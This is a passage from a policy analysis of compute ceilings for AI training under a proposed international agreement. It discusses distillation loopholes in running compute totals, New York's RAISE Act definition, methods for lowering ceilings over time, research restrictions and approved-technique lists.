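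*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the other large models whose developers have adopted this approach. However, *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that some skills carry over much less well than others even when every task goes to the right specialist, partly because fields with longer answers take up more of the training.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, compared the compute used by on-policy distillation (OPD) and reinforcement learning, with students of up to 8 billion parameters. Outside teachers usually gave poor results. On programming problems, reinforcement learning reached 46% accuracy with 6 × 10^17 FLOP, while a student with an outside teacher of 32 billion parameters peaked at 29% after more than 100 times as much compute. Many of these students also wrote increasingly long answers, which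 used more compute. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reported the opposite effect from combining a teacher with the usual rewards. The student picked up the teacher's shorter style, and each training step took less time.

These failures don't contradict the success of R1's students, which learned from stored reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested only teachers that score attempts.

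The teacher that worked reliably was a copy of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning. With this teacher, the student matched the copy's accuracy in mathematics using a fiftieth of the compute spent on the reinforcement learning. Distillation is pointless for one subject, because the developer already has the trained copy, but it saves a lot of compute for several. Liu and colleagues spent 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP on training four specialists and another 1.15 × 10^18, or 8% as much, on combining them. With two subjects, training specialists and distilling them reached the same accuracy as reinforcement learning on both subjects at once, with 42% less compute.

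### A gap in the running total

Combining specialists would let applicants get around a running total of adaptation, the rule that adds up all the training along a model's line of descent. Suppose a team trains four specialists from one base model, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP for each, which is within the limit of 10^23. If combining them takes another 8% of the four specialists' total compute, the final job uses 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

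The combined model starts from the original base model, so none of the specialists is among its ancestors. The register would show 2.9 × 10^22 for a model that draws on nearly 4 × 10^23. (The 8% comes from runs more than 10,000 times smaller, so the true cost at this scale could be quite different.)

The remedy is to treat a teacher like a parent model. If somebody adapted the teacher after the agreement began, the student's running total should include the teacher's. The team could then give each of its four specialists only about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

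A few pages of a teacher's text shouldn't trigger the rule, so the operator could apply it only to teachers that score the student's attempts or write a large share of its training data. A scoring teacher is easy to notice if it runs on the facility's own chips alongside the student. For stored text, the operator would have to rely on what the applicant declares.

### Can followers catch the leaders?

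Epoch AI asked whether distillation lets companies with little compute keep up with those that have far more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and alleges that MiniMax used at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, 10 million would contain 100 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on them would take 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. That run would need approval under the MIRI draft but would use only a fifth of the adaptation limit.

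How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. The R1 students matched other models on GPQA Diamond with several times less pretraining compute, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, they reduced it by a factor of hundreds or more. Savings across a wide range of abilities are smaller. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than their larger counterparts, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

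Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. Companies that distil still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works in many settings, and the leading companies can refuse to sell access to their best models.

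The evidence is thin, as Epoch AI admits, but the distinction between narrow and broad ability seems sound. Distillation saves the most compute on narrow skills, and someone who wants a model for one dangerous task doesn't need a student model that is good at everything, so a facility's compute ceiling gives less protection against that kind of misuse.

The best open models, meaning those with downloadable parameters, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, according to a separate Epoch AI comparison. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thinks the gap opens and closes in cycles, and that open models catch up in half the time with each new generation. Both figures reflect everything open-model developers do, including their own large training runs, so they don't show how much distillation contributes.

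### What a halt would change

If an agreement stopped frontier training everywhere, the best existing model would be the best available teacher, so distillation would mostly spread abilities that already exist. These would come mainly from closed models. The MIRI draft lets companies keep running those models, so customers could keep collecting outputs and using them to train open models. The gap between open and closed models is modest, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 by Epoch AI's measure. But the distilled models could be much smaller than their teachers and run on a few unmonitored chips, without the filters a company puts on its own service.

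The best existing teacher is not a strict upper limit on what a student can achieve. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the student scored 51% in mathematics while its teacher scored 40%, and nobody knows why. A team could also improve a teacher with permitted reinforcement learning, distil it, and repeat the process. Ma and colleagues report that further rounds of this kind help. A running total that included the teachers' compute would end the repetition once the total reached 10^23.

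Without a halt to frontier training, the facility's ceiling would lose much of its purpose. If some countries accepted the ceiling while companies elsewhere kept training larger models, each new frontier model would be a better teacher. A job of 8 × 10^20 FLOP would then produce a better student every year, even if algorithms stopped improving. Lowering the ceiling wouldn't help, because a ceiling low enough to block that job would also block fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens, which takes three times as much compute.

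### Could an operator use New York's definition?

New York briefly had a law that explicitly covered distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the new model's own compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill had no $5 million floor in that clause, so a model distilled in a 26-minute job could have counted as a frontier model.

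In March 2026 Hochul signed an amended version that replaced the old text and brought the law close to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment removed distillation from the definition, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text, published by the New York State Senate, counts the compute used for later modifications towards the 10^26 threshold, as California's law does. A student model that learns from another company's model isn't a modified version of it, so the teacher's compute apparently wouldn't count.

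The old clause wouldn't have worked well at a shared facility, because it would have exempted every distillation the facility could approve. At $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour, $5 million buys between 2.4 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the MIRI ceiling allows for any run.

The wording causes other problems:

- It covered only "supervised learning". A developer could argue that this leaves out teachers that score attempts, since Ma and colleagues implement one version of their method as reinforcement learning.
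- The teacher had to be larger than the student. Xiaomi's specialists were the same size as the model that learned from them, and companies often keep the size of closed models secret.
- The student had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which nobody can check until the training is over.
- The teacher had to exceed 10^26 operations itself. R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so its students would not have counted, and neither would the student of a student.

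These gaps mattered less in New York, where the duties applied only to developers that had already spent over $100 million training frontier models. The clause served mainly to cover large companies' small models.

Pistillo and Villalobos instead recommend that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model, including through distillation. An operator could do this before a job starts by multiplying its compute by ten. But the largest R1 student in the table would then count as 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, still below every limit in the MIRI draft. The multiplier would have to be about 130 for that job to reach the adaptation limit, and the operator would then turn away any distillation larger than DeepSeek's, however harmless.

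Counting the teacher's own arithmetic would do no better, because the applicant could run the teacher elsewhere, as with generated data.

A rule about which teacher models are allowed is more promising than a rule about compute. The application would already name the models that generated or graded the training data, so the operator could accept only teachers from a fixed list, such as models that existed when the agreement began. Models adapted later could join the list with their running totals attached. Honest applicants could easily follow this rule, since they know where their data came from.

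A dishonest applicant could present a new model's outputs as human writing or as the work of a permitted teacher. Analysts have tried to identify a student model's teachers from the words and phrases it overuses, and some concluded that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. An operator could ask for the applicant's data records because of it, but could not treat it as proof that the declaration was false.

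## How should a ceiling be revised as it wears down?

People who propose compute ceilings expect to lower them, mainly because better algorithms and data make the models just below any fixed figure more capable. Regulators who use compute thresholds instead face pressure to raise them, mainly because bigger budgets and cheaper chips put more models above the figure each year.

### Why thresholds go up and ceilings come down

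Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the thresholds that governments have written into law. They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assume that 30% to 40% of it will go to training released models. They then divide that share between large and small runs in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

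"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 165. There were about 30 in April 2025. Above 10^26 FLOP, it forecasts 45 to 148. The true counts for 2020–2023 all fell within the ranges the method predicted, but this is a weak test because the method was built using data from those same years.

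Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure drops to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms. Both forecasts leave out adaptations of existing models (DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model), so a regulator who had to deal with each version separately would have more to handle than the forecasts include.

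Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could handle the resulting reports by hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models, or could exclude some models altogether. Raising the threshold is the simplest way to exclude them.

A ceiling doesn't create this backlog, because nobody may train models above it. The operator has to worry about what a run just below the ceiling can produce. *The Closing Window* therefore concludes that governments must lower a compute limit once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models without exceeding it.

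The EU AI Act's *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it lets more developers reach it. The Commission can make the change by delegated act, a procedure for amending details of a law without passing a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act gives no formula for the adjustment.

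So far the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, with periodic reviews. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it hadn't committed to doing so.

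### Choosing the next figure

A fixed timetable would be the easiest method to run. For example, a treaty could cut the ceiling to a third of its previous level every January. Applicants would know years ahead what they could train, and nobody would have to negotiate each reduction.

But a timetable would require the treaty's drafters to guess the rate of progress in advance. Suppose they chose threefold a year and the true rate was tenfold. After three years the ceiling would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, 37 times higher than the 10^21 needed to hold capability constant. The opposite mistake would make it 37 times too low. A timetable also can't adjust to a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress.

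Another option is to tie the limit to the largest current training runs. Kumar and Manning studied thresholds that cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest one. In their middle forecast, such a threshold would catch 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, although the range for a single year is roughly 6 to 35. A regulator could plan for a fairly steady number of models much more easily than for one that keeps growing.

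The same method works badly for a ceiling. A ceiling at a tenth of the largest known run would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the ceiling would reach roughly 10^27 FLOP within two years. A facility might accept this if it only wanted to avoid helping anyone reach the frontier, but the models it allowed would become more dangerous every year.

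The method would also give an absurd result under a worldwide halt, because it would keep lowering the ceiling even if algorithms stopped improving. If each year's ceiling were a tenth of the previous year's largest run, the ceiling would fall at least tenfold a year, since every lawful run would be below the previous ceiling.

Tests more directly measure what a ceiling is meant to limit, which is how capable models become. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body test any model trained within the limits and use the results to revise those limits. If models trained just below 10^24 FLOP became noticeably more capable from one year to the next, the body would have direct evidence that the ceiling was wearing down, whether the cause was better data, better algorithms or distillation.

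The facility could also measure the rate itself by training three general models each year with the best permitted methods, using 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. If the 3 × 10^23 FLOP model matched the previous year's 10^24 FLOP model, the compute needed for that capability would have fallen by a factor of about 3.3, and the ceiling could fall by the same factor. At the prices assumed earlier, the three runs would cost about $1.5 to $3 million.

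Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous only after someone has trained it. *The Closing Window* argues that nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Training creates many copies on different machines, and the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The authority would therefore have to lower the ceiling when models reach a warning level well below real danger. Tests can also underestimate a model, because someone may later find a prompting method that makes it perform much better.

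Expert revision lets people weigh all this evidence, but the outcome depends heavily on who can block a decision. In the MIRI draft, the technical body proposes changes, and the United States and China, the first members of its Executive Council, can each veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can change a FLOP limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

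Either country could therefore restore the old, higher ceiling by withholding its approval. Thirty days is also short compared with the jobs being limited. A 10^24 run takes about a month on 1,000 H100s, so an applicant could wait for the emergency limit to lapse and finish only a month late.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. It does, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten, which would be necessary as algorithms improved. Their draft provides for a review conference every three years. In that time, a fixed ceiling would come to allow training that initially needed 27 times as much compute if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or 1,000 times as much if they became ten times as efficient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may have to be shorter.

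A better rule would make reductions automatic. The ceiling could fall on a moderate timetable unless both countries agreed to delay a step. The yearly test runs could show whether the timetable was too fast or too slow. An emergency reduction could stay in force until both countries voted to lift it. That would give the director-general a lot of power, so governments might accept it only for reductions up to a set size.

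### Who loses access as the ceiling falls

Suppose the operator lowers the ceiling just fast enough to hold the capability of the largest lawful run constant. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then fall to 10^22 in about 4.2 years at threefold annual progress, 2 years at tenfold and 1.1 years at sixtyfold. The table shows how many months it would take the adaptation limit to exclude various projects if it fell from 10^23 at the same rates.

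| Project | 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New models, from 10^24** | | | |
| xTrimo, a protein model | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 13B, an open language model | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Evo 2 7B, a DNA model | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| Pythia 12B, a language model for research | 42 | 20 | 11 |
| Evo 1, a DNA model | 47 | 23 | 13 |
| **Adaptations, from 10^23** | | | |
| Adding a language to a 70-billion-parameter model | 9 | 5 | 3 |
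| Qwen2.5-Math | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B on 1 billion tokens | 41 | 19 | 11 |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 83 | 40 | 22 |

The ceiling would rule out large protein models and fully open language models first. A ministry that wanted to add its language to a large model would lose that option within a year even at threefold progress. Ordinary fine-tuning of small models would remain possible for nearly seven years at that rate, but for less than two at sixtyfold.

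Some of these users would lose less than the table suggests. The ceiling falls because training methods improve, so by the time it excluded OLMo 2 13B, a team using up-to-date methods could train an equally good model with less compute.

However, the estimates of progress come from general language models. Methods for training models on DNA or proteins may improve more slowly. If so, lowering the ceiling at the language-model rate would make the best lawful biology model worse each year. Researchers who study how models learn sometimes need to repeat an old training run exactly, which takes as many operations as it did the first time. A ministry working with a language that has little written text probably gains less than others from better web-page filtering.

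Kumar and Manning's data give a rough idea of how many developers a lower ceiling would affect. By the end of 2023 there were 19 notable models above 10^24 FLOP and 54 above 10^23, so lowering the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 would have nearly tripled the number of notable models excluded. The total number of models excluded would be much higher, because small research models rarely qualify as notable. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025, of which only 156 were notable.

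The operator couldn't lower only the ceiling, either. If the ceiling fell to 10^22 and the Monitored Threshold stayed at 10^22, no lawful run would need approval, and the authority would no longer see what small runs could achieve. To keep the hundredfold gap between the two, the Monitored Threshold would have to fall to 10^20. A machine with eight H100s passes that in about nine hours, so much university fine-tuning would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

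The limit on chips outside monitored facilities would also come under pressure to fall. Scher and colleagues expect the size of cluster that needs monitoring to shrink as fast as the compute needed for a given capability. On that basis, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to one after 2.5 years if progress were threefold a year, 1.2 years if it were tenfold, or 8 months if it were sixtyfold. They think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, and consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable even if it were possible.

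### Limiting research

Nobody can lower these limits forever, so the MIRI draft also proposes slowing the progress that wears them down. Slowing progress from tenfold to threefold a year would extend the time before a ceiling had to fall a hundredfold from two years to about four, and slowing it to 1.5-fold would extend it to about 11.

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. States couldn't fund, teach or publish banned research, or let anyone in their territory carry it out. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate models and drug discovery, would remain legal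 as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but see no way to avoid them, because a limit on compute alone does not stop algorithms from improving. Steady algorithmic progress would at least give warning that the agreement was failing, but a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer might not. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's large models, might need so little compute that no ceiling would affect it.

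*The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reaches a similar conclusion. A compute limit works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit stay harmless. The paper rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method that others already know. It argues that governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

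The clearest objection is to the loss of scientific freedom. The draft would have governments track researchers' jobs, interview them, and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. But they note that American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979, the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

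The boundary between general and specific research is also less clear than the draft requires. The Transformer came out of work on machine translation, which would have looked like a permitted application. Officials would have had to recognise its wider importance before anyone had shown it, or ban a promising translation method because it might be useful elsewhere.

Enforcement looks feasible for the large companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Many would obey the law, and governments could pay others to do different work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Useful experiments can also be tiny. Gundlach and colleagues used eight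 older chips, which would have gone unmonitored under the draft.

*The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Keeping inspectors out would be a problem even if no secret AI research existed, because rivals couldn't confirm its absence. A ban could also hide the rate of progress, since people who broke it wouldn't publish their results. The authority might then keep a ceiling that a secret laboratory had already made obsolete.

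The biggest weakness may be AI itself, because a rule that governs human researchers does little if models can do the research. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, which Scher and colleagues thought acceptable because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI much by themselves. That judgement is harder to defend now, given METR's more recent estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An agreement signed now would probably also have to monitor what people do with existing models, which is much harder than monitoring training.

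These objections make a complete ban unrealistic, but a partial one could still keep a ceiling effective for longer. Keeping the large companies from developing better methods would remove much of the money and compute behind current progress, even if small groups carried on.

### A list of approved techniques

A shared facility can control which methods its users apply, even though it can't control research around the world. Under the MIRI draft, any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft's definition of AI methods covers model designs, training algorithms, ways of dividing work among chips, and methods for selecting or generating data, but not prompting or anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters. An unfamiliar algorithm in the training code would be evidence of banned research.

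In effect, this creates two ceilings for new models. A run can use up to 10^24 FLOP with approved methods, but only 10^22 with other methods. A breakthrough made elsewhere would be far less useful to an applicant at the facility, and the operator would have time to test the method in small runs before deciding whether to approve it.

Some of the burden would fall on scientists. A biology group that invented a better design for DNA models couldn't use it in a large run until the technical body added it to the list, and either the United States or China could veto the addition. The operator could reduce this burden by approving some techniques for only one type of data, so that a design for DNA sequences wouldn't automatically become available for language models.

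The list should also affect how fast the ceiling falls. The facility's ceiling needs to fall only as fast as approved methods and available data improve. If the operator lowered it to match progress everywhere while holding users to old methods, the models those users could train would keep getting worse. Secret research would still be a reason to tighten the limits on unmonitored chips, but not to reduce the compute allowed for a job whose code inspectors had already checked.

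The main gap would be data, because the draft lists approved methods but not approved datasets. An applicant could use an approved method on a much better dataset, or distil a stronger existing model with a technique that has been on the list from the start. Inspectors could see the training data but would have no list to check it against. So the ceiling would still have to come down over time, though probably more slowly than at a facility that accepted every new method.
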